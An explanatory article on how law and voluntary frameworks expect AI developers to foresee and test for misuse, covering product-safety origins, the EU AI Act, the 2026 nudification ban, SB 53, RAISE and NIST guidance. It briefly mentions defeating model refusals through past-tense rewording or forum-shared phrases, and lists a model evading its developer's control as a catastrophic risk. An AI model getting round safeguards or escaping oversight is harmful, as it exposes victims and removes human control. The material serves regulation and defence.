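# Foreseeing the misuse of AI systems and testing for it

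## What misuse is and why safety rules ask developers to foresee it

Misuse of an AI system is use outside the purpose for which its maker offers it, whether or not the user means harm. A person who relies on a general chatbot to diagnose a rash misuses it, and so does a fraudster who has it write messages in a bank's name. Laws, technical standards and voluntary guidelines on AI now call on developers to foresee such uses, design against them and test the system under those conditions. Much of this work concerns language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and learn from very large amounts of text to produce, translate and summarise language. Makers of machinery and household goods have faced the same expectation for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

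### Four ways a product does harm

A kitchen knife can illustrate four things that people tend to confuse. If a cook cuts a finger while slicing onions, an intended use has gone wrong, because the knife was as sharp as it should be and the cook was using it as the maker expected. If someone opens a paint tin with the knife and the blade slips, that is unintended use, which is outside the knife's intended purpose but not meant to cause harm. A robber who threatens a shopkeeper with the knife commits deliberate misuse, which requires an intention to do harm. If the handle comes off because of a bad rivet, the knife has malfunctioned, meaning that it failed to work as its maker intended.

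Safety rules treat the four differently. *Road vehicles* (2022), a standard for driver assistance and automated driving from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers harm caused by shortcomings in a system's design or performance when nothing has broken, as well as misuse that a carmaker could reasonably foresee. It leaves faults to a separate series of standards and excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Rules for language models can hardly exclude deliberate misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only deliberate misuse.

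Improving an AI model may make it safer for honest users but also more useful to dishonest ones, so it does not reduce all four kinds of harm together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts AI risks partly by whether anyone intends the harm, and partly by whether the model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted. Deliberate misuse mostly relies on the model succeeding. For example, a model that writes better gives a fraudster a more convincing message. Malfunction is failure by definition. Unintended use can involve both success and failure, as when a chatbot's wrong diagnosis harms a patient who believed it partly because it was fluent.

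### How product safety came to include misuse

Customers do not always use products as instructed, and safety standards no longer treat this as the customer's problem. ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish a guide for standards committees, Guide 51. Its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defined reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier does not intend but that may happen, "induced by the design of the product" together with common human behaviour. The 1999 edition dropped the reference to design and required only that the use might result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its wording survives in *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects*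 (2014), keeps that test and specifies that it covers the behaviour of all types of users, including children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

The idea spread to particular industries. EU machinery law obliges manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, according to *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* by KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety in standards. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, uses nearly the same definition and adds that misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". Intentional misuse need not be malicious, as when a nurse goes against the instructions and silences an alarm so that a patient can sleep.

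The disposable cigarette lighter is an example of how the requirement affects a physical product. Manufacturers don't intend small children to play with lighters, but any parent could predict that they will. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) adopted a rule on lighters in 1993, it attributed more than 5,000 house fires, about 150 deaths and more than 1,000 injuries a year to children under five.

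Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which here is the flame. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Likelihood depends on exposure to the hazard (a lighter left on a low table), on whether the dangerous event occurs (the child gets a flame) and on the chance of avoiding the harm (an adult in the room). Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. The CPSC expected its rule to prevent about 100 of the 150 deaths a year, leaving a residual risk of around 50 deaths a year. Ann Brown, who chaired the CPSC when the rule took effect, called child resistance "only a second line of defense".

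The rule sets a test that lighters must pass and lets manufacturers choose the mechanism. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for cigarette lighters*, at least 85 percent of the children on a test panel must be unable to operate the lighter. The mechanism must also reset itself after every use, last as long as the lighter, be hard to override and keep normal use safe. Testers give a stand-in lighter to 100 children. The design passes if 10 or fewer can operate it and fails if 19 or more can. If the number is from 11 to 18, testers add another 100 children, and the CPSC explains that the design then fails if 31 or more of the 200 succeed.

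The Code of Federal Regulations' *Findings* (2012) explain why the Commission set the pass mark at 85 percent. A mark of 80 percent would have saved a little money but given up disproportionately more safety, and many firms could not have reached 90 percent. The Commission estimated that the rule would cost consumers about $90 million a year, or roughly 20 cents a lighter, and bring yearly benefits of $205 million to $270 million. It also conceded that stiffer lighters might drive some adults back to matches, which would undo part of the gain. The rule exempts most of the expensive refillable lighters but covers novelty lighters, which look like other objects and which the Commission thought especially appealing to children. Novelty lighters fit the 1990 definition because their design itself invites the misuse.

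Changing the lighter is more reliable than putting a warning to parents on the label. ISO/IEC rank information for users last among the ways to reduce risk because people may not follow it, and a three-year-old cannot read it. The manufacturer, however, can alter every lighter at once. The same reasoning underlies the demands on AI developers, but many of them have a harder task, because they must guard against people who intend harm, and a child-resistant lever would not stop an arsonist.

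### Why a language model fits the idea badly

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* copies the product-safety definition of foreseeable misuse almost word for word, adding interaction with other systems, and defines risk much as Guide 51 does. But the Act's idea of harm is wider, because it counts breaches of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, along with death, injury and damage to property.

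A lighter has one purpose, so anyone can tell whether someone is using it or playing with it. The Act's term for most large language models is "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Writing a payment reminder and writing a fraudulent one are much the same task, and often only the sender's intention separates them. A developer can try to separate use from misuse by stating the model's purpose, but a narrow statement makes most of what customers do misuse, and a broad one, such as "help with writing", excludes very little. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings like this, where so many situations can arise that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all.

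Models also reach people through products that their developers have never seen. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, the trained program itself, from a system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a chat window, web access and content filters. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. When one company runs its customer-service chatbot on another company's model, the model's developer knows more about what the model can do, and the company running the chatbot knows more about who is using it. A lighter manufacturer has both kinds of knowledge about its product. The law also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or commissions one, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. Many products rely on a small number of models, so a weakness in one model can appear in every product that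 uses it.

A language model's abilities are hard to predict before it is trained. An engineer can calculate how hot a lighter's flame will burn before the factory makes the first one. A language model's abilities come from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model gets better at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers do not program in the ability to find a flaw in software or imitate a bank's tone. More data, more computing power and larger models often improve performance, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that these factors are an imprecise guide to particular abilities and an uncertain guide to misuse. ISO/IEC bases foreseeability on "the collective experience of the end user population". For lighters, that meant years of fire statistics, but no such record exists for a new AI ability.

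Deliberate misuse also weakens the test. The children on a lighter panel do not study the mechanism beforehand or tell the next panel how they beat it. People who want harmful help from a model can do both, and may need little effort to succeed. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past models' refusals by putting harmful requests into the past tense. They add that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. An 85 percent pass mark for a language model would cover only the attacks that testers tried, and might be out of date once someone thought of another.

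Developers can foresee some misuse of a general-purpose model because much of what they need to know lies outside the model. Fraud, harassment and break-ins to computer networks have long histories, and the people who investigate them know how they work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier; the rest may require equipment, materials or a means of distribution. Developers can find out which steps hold criminals back today and watch for a model that removes those obstacles, even if they cannot say exactly what the next model will be able to do.

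### The sequence of work, and an example

The example assistant is an invented product. A company buys access to a language model from its developer and uses it to build an assistant that can search the web and make and edit images. Anyone can open an account. The company advertises help with everyday questions, writing and pictures. The company did not train the model, but it writes the model's standing instructions, chooses the tools and decides who may use them.

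Under the Act, the company is the assistant's provider, and the firm that sold the company access to the model is the model's provider. A travel agency whose staff use the assistant to answer customers is a deployer. A person who uses it at home to plan a holiday is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

All four kinds of harm can occur with an AI assistant. Intended use can cause harm if a tenant asks for a short summary of a lease, gets an accurate one and overlooks a clause that no short summary would include. It is a malfunction if the assistant gives a train time that appears on none of the pages it searched. Someone with chest pain who asks it whether to see a doctor, and stays at home on its advice, is using it in an unintended way. A pupil who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version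 is deliberately misusing it.

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder or easier to detect, from training a model to refuse certain requests to checking who its users are. A red team is a group of people or programs that try to misuse a system so that its developer can learn where it is weak. The table shows each step of this work for one case, messages that impersonate a bank.

| Step | What the company does |
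|---|---|
| Define | States what the assistant is for and who is likely to use it, and places impersonation outside that purpose |
| List | Writes a misuse scenario: who the fraudster is, what the assistant contributes, what the victims lose |
| Rank | Weighs the scenario against others by likelihood and severity, and asks what the assistant adds to what a fraudster could already do |
| Design | Chooses safeguards, such as refusals and limits on sending near-identical requests |
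| Test | Sets a red team to obtain the messages anyway, then repairs what it finds |
| Release | Decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and for which users |
| Monitor | Looks for the pattern in real use, closes accounts and adds new tricks to the list |

Published procedures divide the work a little differently. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, for instance, makes protecting a model against theft a separate objective, and public disclosure another. But both it and ISO/IEC describe the process as a loop, partly because measures have side effects. ISO/IEC warns standards committees against reducing one risk in a way that creates another that is intolerable. If the company stopped the assistant from discussing any message that appears to come from a bank, it would hamper the fraudster but also turn away the pensioner who pastes in a suspicious text and asks whether it is real.

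## Which misuse the law expects developers to foresee

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out the duty to foresee misuse through a definition in Article 3 and a risk-management requirement in Article 9. An amendment of July 2026 postponed Article 9. It also made foreseeable misuse part of the test for banning a product in cases involving sexual images of people who have not consented or child sexual abuse material.

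### What counts as misuse under the AI Act

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The phrase "other systems" matters for a product like the example assistant because another company's program may send it thousands of requests that no person reads.

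This test depends partly on the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider could not turn a use into misuse by forbidding it in the terms of service while promoting it in examples or marketing. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises companies to make the exclusion consistent across contracts, marketing and technical documents. The guidelines are a draft for consultation, and the final version will not be binding.

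The classification matters because Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of what they do, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people's credit. Others are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The company behind the example assistant advertises it for a broad range of tasks. If the company never rules out ranking job applicants, that use could count as intended under the draft guidelines, and the assistant would be a high-risk system. If the company rules it out clearly everywhere, ranking applicants becomes misuse, but Article 9 no longer applies to the assistant, so the company has no duty under it to evaluate that misuse. An employer who then adapts the assistant to rank applicants may take on the provider's obligations instead, because the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose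 in a way that makes it high-risk.

### What providers must do about it

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify and analyse the risks of using the system for its intended purpose, estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use "and under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse", evaluate any further risks that appear in data from real use, and adopt measures in response.

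Article 9(2)(d) directs risk management measures at the risks identified under point (a), which covers only the intended purpose. Read literally, it would require providers to evaluate the risks of misuse but not to address them. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 9(5), which requires providers to reduce risks "identified and evaluated" under all of paragraph 2 as far as is technically feasible, and to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

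Under the European Commission's *Recital 65*, providers should mitigate risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Recitals guide the reading of an EU law but create no duties of their own. This one describes foreseeable misuse as what one may reasonably expect from "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system. The quoted phrase comes from the 1999 edition of Guide 51. A provider therefore has to consider its own product and users, and a generic list of things people do with AI would not be enough. Where misuse may create risks, the provider should describe the circumstances in the instructions for the deployer.

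Recital 65 also states that dealing with foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the system, although it encourages such training where necessary and appropriate. This is a large concession for language models, because training a model to refuse is one of the most common safeguards.

Article 9(3) further limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or "adequate technical information". Telling a deployer that a tool works badly on certain data may prevent a mistake, so the risk of that mistake stays within the duty even if no design change would help. But instructions will not deter a fraudster, so for deliberate misuse the question is usually whether the provider could reasonably have built the product differently.

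The testing rules in Article 9(6) to 9(8) do not mention misuse. Under Article 9(6), providers must test a system to find the most suitable measures and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9(7) allows tests in real-world conditions. Article 9(8) requires testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance and suited to the intended purpose. The Act thus ties its thresholds to how well the system does its intended job, unlike the American rule on cigarette lighters, which sets its pass mark for the misuse itself, a child working the lighter.

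This gives a provider only a weak argument for not testing misuse at all, because testing has to identify the right measures and some of those measures concern misuse. The provider would also struggle to show that the remaining risk is acceptable without trying the misuse or finding equivalent evidence. Still, the Act lets the provider decide what that evidence should be.

### The draft European standard

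Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one on risk management, prEN 18228. If the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. That has not happened yet. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft of the standard from May 2026, which the two bodies sent to their national members for comment with a warning that it may change without notice.

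The draft repeats the Act's definition and adds two notes. Under one, foreseeable behaviour includes "the behaviour of all types of relevant users", and under the other, foreseeable misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The risk analysis has a separate clause on identifying such misuse. It comes after the clause on intended purpose and before those on the system's characteristics and on hazards, so a provider following that order would identify foreseeable misuse before hazards.

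CEN-CENELEC's draft would also require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, but it does not specify what level is acceptable. The draft goes a little further on testing than the Act, which defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose. A note in the draft says that checking whether a system conforms includes checking that its overall residual risk is acceptable under foreseeable misuse too.

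### Whether the definition covers deliberate misuse

Lawyers can read Article 3(13) as covering only the carelessness, haste and improvisation of ordinary users, or as covering criminals as well. Article 9 does not apply yet, so the courts have not had to choose between these readings. The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

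The narrow reading starts from the origin of the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" in product safety, where the typical case is a child with a lighter or a worker who takes a shortcut. Developers can predict that some people will commit fraud, but it is much harder to predict the method a particular fraudster will use against a particular system. Recital 110, on general-purpose models, also refers to "intentional misuse", which suggests that the drafters did not think "misuse" alone always covered intentional misuse.

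The law's structure also offers some support. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, found that the Act does more to protect AI systems from attack than to stop people using them as weapons. It attributes this partly to legislators' deliberate choice to avoid regulating fraud and cyberattacks twice, since both were already crimes.

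On the other side, the definition does not depend on intention. It requires only that the use be outside the intended purpose and that human behaviour make it foreseeable, and much crime meets both conditions. The note in prEN 18228 also supports including crime, but less decisively than it may seem, because "intentional" can mean only that someone departed from the instructions on purpose, like the nurse who silences an alarm. A reader could accept the note and still exclude anyone who wants to cause harm.

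The best argument for the wide reading comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. It uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in a ban on systems that produce non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. People who misuse a general image tool to make such material usually do so on purpose. A recital to the amendment also counts "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of a provider's safeguards as foreseeable misuse. Since the definitions in Article 3 apply to the whole Act, the same words should not exclude deliberate misuse in Article 9.

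The wide reading looks stronger than it did before July 2026, because the recital introduces circumvention with the word "including", which normally marks an example of something the term already covers. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that legislators stretched the term for one unusually serious harm, and that a recital cannot change a definition. Even the wide reading does not make providers answerable for every crime, because the misuse must still be reasonably foreseeable and Article 9(3) still excludes risks that they cannot reasonably reduce.

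Some uncertainty would remain even if everyone accepted the wide reading. The Elcano Royal Institute objects that "reasonably foreseeable" is open to many interpretations and expects companies to exploit this. It cites OpenAI's argument in court that it was not responsible for a person's use of ChatGPT for self-harm because this was, among other things, misuse and "unforeseeable use". Article 9 requires providers to evaluate misuse, so showing that something was misuse would not be enough. The provider would also have to show that the misuse was not reasonably foreseeable, or that neither design nor information could reasonably have reduced the risk.

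### A recruiter, a warning and a criminal

Suppose a company sells a tool for scoring job applicants, which is a high-risk system under the Act. An employer buys it for recruitment, and a recruiter later runs the files of existing staff through it to decide whom to dismiss. This is foreseeable misuse on either reading. The recruiter already has the tool, the staff files contain much the same information as job applications, and employers that hire people also dismiss them.

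The provider should therefore evaluate this use before selling the tool. A score designed to compare applicants may be a poor measure of how well someone has done a job for ten years, and that person could lose their income because of a mistake. The provider should describe the problem in the instructions and could make the tool accept only applications for a vacancy. The employer would also be at fault, since Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions.

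Now suppose that the tool scores applications with foreign qualifications unreliably, so the instructions require a person to read each one, and the tool displays a warning beside it. A recruiter with 400 applications ignores the warnings. The intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", so skipping the check is misuse, and it is easy to predict when recruiters are short of time. Besides displaying the warning, the provider has to estimate how often recruiters will ignore it and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the tool could withhold the score until someone has opened the application.

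Whether Article 9 covers misuse by a criminal depends on the dispute over deliberate misuse. Suppose a fraudster poses as an employer, opens an account and gets the tool to reveal applicants' home addresses and dates of birth, which it normally withholds. On the narrow reading, this falls under the Act's cybersecurity requirements, data protection law and criminal law, while on the wide reading it also falls under Article 9 if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it.

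The provider can foresee this without guessing the exact trick. Identity thieves have always wanted addresses and dates of birth, and simple rewording has gotten past models' refusals before. A provider that knows both facts can foresee that someone will try, and can keep the data where the tool can't access it. If the fraudster instead relies on an unknown flaw that took specialists months to find, the provider has a much stronger argument that the risk was unforeseeable or beyond what it could reasonably prevent.

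### The 2026 ban on some image generators

The example assistant may never be a high-risk system, but the amendment can still apply to it because of its image tools. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, users of the chatbot Grok had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

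The ban is in two new points of Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. One covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence.

A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. Michael McNamara, who co-led Parliament's work on the amendment, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", which is accurate for apps built to undress people. The ban applies to a general image tool only if two conditions are met. The first is that the system's design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The second is that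 the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent the material, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to correct observed or reported misuse.

In a recital, the European Union lists measures that a provider could take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering user inputs and system outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital also allows for differences between systems, including whether the developer has released a system for anyone to download and alter.

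Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. A marketing agency that uses a poorly protected image tool for ordinary advertisements does not break it, though the tool's provider may. The pupil who asks the example assistant for a nude version of a classmate's photograph does not break it either, because a private user is not a deployer. Criminal law may well apply to the pupil, but the AI Act applies to the company, which should have foreseen such a request.

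The ban makes it harder for companies to test their safeguards, because a tester who tries to make a system produce child sexual abuse material may succeed. Another recital allows testers to use a system legitimately in red-teaming and evaluation to check that it complies with the ban, but only where national law offers the defence that the tester acted with legal authority. A company should therefore check the law of the country where its testers work before they begin.

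### Who is liable when users defeat safeguards

While the amendment was still under negotiation, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief that supported the ban but warned about its effect on careful providers. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that no one can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard, and noted that people share ways to do so in online forums. If the law held providers liable for every conceivable use, a provider that had taken every reasonable precaution could still face a penalty. They were especially worried about open-source developers, who cannot control what others do with a model once they have downloaded it.

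They proposed limiting liability to companies that lack adequate safeguards or fail to act when misuse occurs. If someone removes the safeguards from another developer's model and builds a product on it, that person should be liable, not the original developer. The final text largely follows this approach. If a user defeats a safeguard, the provider is not in breach as long as its measures were reasonable and adequate and it corrects the misuse it learns about.

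Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would have exempted systems that people can get around only with "considerable effort", whereas the law refers to "significant technical modification". The difference may matter in practice. Someone might spend considerable effort over weeks looking for a sentence that defeats a filter, but typing it does not modify the system. Once the sentence appears on a forum, anyone can reproduce the result. The provider would then find it hard to rely on how difficult the trick was to discover, and would do better to show how quickly it responded.

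Nobody yet knows how strictly the authorities will apply terms such as "reasonable and adequate". The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new prohibitions, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Shortly before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reported. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

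### When the high-risk rules start

The European Union has postponed the duties in Article 9, partly because the technical standards were late. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For those that are high-risk because of product law, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As Paul, Weiss point out, the duties will start on the new dates whether or not the standards are ready.

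A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool sold in early 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore stay outside Article 9 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

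Different rules apply to the developer that sold model access to the company behind the example assistant. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. The Act defines that risk partly by the damage a model does, or could foreseeably do, to people's health, safety and rights and to society more widely. Foreseeability here applies to the harm, so a provider can't exclude a harm by classifying the use that causes it as misuse.

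The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory. Signatories must always consider four risks and look for others. The four are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and humans losing control of a model.

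Signatories must develop risk scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. The Code requires an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail but does not specify either, so one company could write two pages and another fifty. Signatories then use the scenarios to model how harm could occur and to estimate how likely and how severe it would be.

The Code clearly covers deliberate misuse. Where a scenario involves people misusing the model, testers must try at least as hard to draw out its abilities as those people realistically could. Safeguards must also withstand attempts to defeat them, including tricks that get past the model's refusals and further training that removes them. The duty is otherwise narrow. The scenarios are unlikely to include a person with chest pain who stays at home on a chatbot's advice, unless the provider treats the combined effect of many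 such cases as a systemic risk.

### California and New York

California and New York also use foreseeability to single out very large harms, and neither requires developers to list the ordinary ways people misuse their products. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

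The incident must also take one of a few forms. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Acting without meaningful human oversight, it may carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. Only help with weapons is clearly deliberate misuse by a person. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so its definition roughly accounts for marginal risk. Defrauding pensioners one at a time would not qualify, even if the developer could easily foresee it.

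New York's legislature at first used foreseeability differently, to help decide when a developer was responsible for harm that someone else caused with its model. Under the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, such harm counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This came closer than the AI Act to answering when a developer is responsible for a criminal's choices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, which then replaced much of its text with wording modelled on California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires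 developers to deal with foreseeable catastrophic risks but omits the earlier test for harm caused by someone else.

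## What voluntary frameworks count as foreseeable and realistic misuse

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to the example assistant only if it is a high-risk system, but the company behind it still needs to work out how people might misuse it. Voluntary frameworks offer methods for doing this. They differ most in whose behaviour they cover. NIST's general framework on AI risk covers everyone who uses a system outside its intended purpose, including the person who asks the assistant about chest pain. NIST's separate draft guidelines on misuse cover only people who mean to do harm. Under them, developers should consider whether a scenario is realistic as well as foreseeable.

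### NIST's general framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size in any sector. One part of it, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out what a system is for and what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them).

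NIST's framework covers misuse under its map function. NIST advises organisations to consult a diverse internal team, outside collaborators, end users and communities the system may affect. Among other things, this should help them identify foreseeable harm from the intended use and anticipate "risks of the use of AI systems beyond intended use". That phrase is broad enough to cover both patients and fraudsters, and NIST does not limit it to reasonably foreseeable uses.

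But the phrase appears only in the explanatory text, and none of the numbered outcomes in the map function mentions misuse. Under Map 1.1, organisations document the system's intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses, types of users and deployment settings. Under Map 5.1, they estimate the likelihood and size of each impact based on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. Incident reports would include many cases of fraud, but a company that relied mainly on expected use could complete every outcome without describing any criminal use. While the framework was a draft, researchers at UC Berkeley recommended that mapping include "misuse/abuse cases" and foreseeable "off label" uses. The final Map 1.1 includes potentially beneficial uses, which they had also recommended, but not misuse cases.

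The measure function is more specific about ordinary testing. Organisations should test a system before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions similar to real use, and document any risk they cannot or will not measure. They should involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The system should also fail safely, particularly when someone uses it beyond the limits of its knowledge. Testers of the example assistant would check whether it sends the person with chest pain to a doctor. The function's outcomes include evaluating security, but none calls for a red team.

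A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome, and NIST lets organisations borrow "as many – or as few" of these as they like. A company's statement that it follows the framework is therefore weak evidence that it has thought about misuse. Anyone judging the company's work should ask to see the uses it wrote down.

NIST is also revising the framework and will update the Playbook to match. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing misinformation matters most here, because spreading falsehoods is a familiar form of deliberate misuse. Companies could still list it, but the framework would no longer mention it.

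### Two profiles that name misuse directly

According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the institute added a Generative AI Profile in July 2024 to help organisations identify the particular risks of systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists 12 risks. Some, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images, mostly involve deliberate misuse. Another, called human-AI configuration, includes people relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it, usually with no bad intent. In an earlier draft, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), NIST asked reviewers whether to sort the risks into classes, one of them misuse by humans. Sorting them cleanly is difficult because a model can give the same dangerous advice to someone who wanted it and to someone who did not.

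The profile also recommends red-teaming by experts, members of the public or both together, as well as field tests of how people interact with a system in practice. NIST warns that developers' current pre-release tests may not closely match the conditions of real use.

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity publishes a profile for developers of general-purpose models to use alongside NIST's framework or the ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk. Version 1.1 appeared in January 2025. The profile fills a gap in NIST's Map 1.1 by having developers identify reasonably foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses" of a model. In security work, abuse usually means misuse by someone hostile, so the phrase roughly covers both careless users and criminals. The profile also recommends using red teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses.

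### Guidelines for deliberate misuse only

The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which the U.S. AI Safety Institute released in January 2025, addresses the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to harm public safety or national security. It defines public safety to include public health and economic security. The harms it covers range from chemical weapons to sexual images of real people who have not consented.

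A "dual-use foundation model" is a large, broadly trained model that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to perform that well at them. A model that refuses to help with cyberattacks still qualifies if it has the underlying ability. The institute accepts that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, but does not cover them.

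The guidelines also concern only marginal risk, the additional or new risk that a model introduces. The fraudster who impersonates a bank is a borderline case, because one person emptying a few accounts hardly threatens economic security and fraudsters wrote convincing messages before language models existed. But the institute lists cooperation against AI-enabled fraud among its examples of protective measures, so it evidently considers fraud at least somewhat relevant.

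The developer has seven objectives: to identify potential misuse before building the model, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft where necessary, measure the risk of misuse, apply safeguards before release, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose how it did all this. The practices suggested under each objective are optional. A developer that prefers another method can document why that method works at least as well.

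The main audience is the company that first develops a model. The institute calls the company behind the example assistant an application developer, and that company should start from what the model's developer has told it about misuse. The institute directs application developers particularly to the objectives on safeguards and monitoring, because their decisions about tools, users and setting can change the model's original risk.

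### What makes a scenario realistic

According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, whether a foreseeable use would lead to harm depends on much more than the model. It also depends on the motives, resources and constraints of malicious people. They usually need to complete a whole chain of tasks, may already have better tools, and have to get past society's defences.

In the bank fraud example, a teenager with one phone would want different things from the assistant than a criminal group with a large list of stolen phone numbers. The group has to write a message, send it in bulk without being blocked, build a fake login page, collect passwords, pass the bank's checks and move the money before anyone freezes it. The assistant could help with the message and perhaps the page, but the group could instead copy a real message from the bank or write one with a downloaded model that nobody monitors.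 The main obstacles may be bulk sending and moving the money, and phone companies and banks have more control over those than the assistant's maker does.

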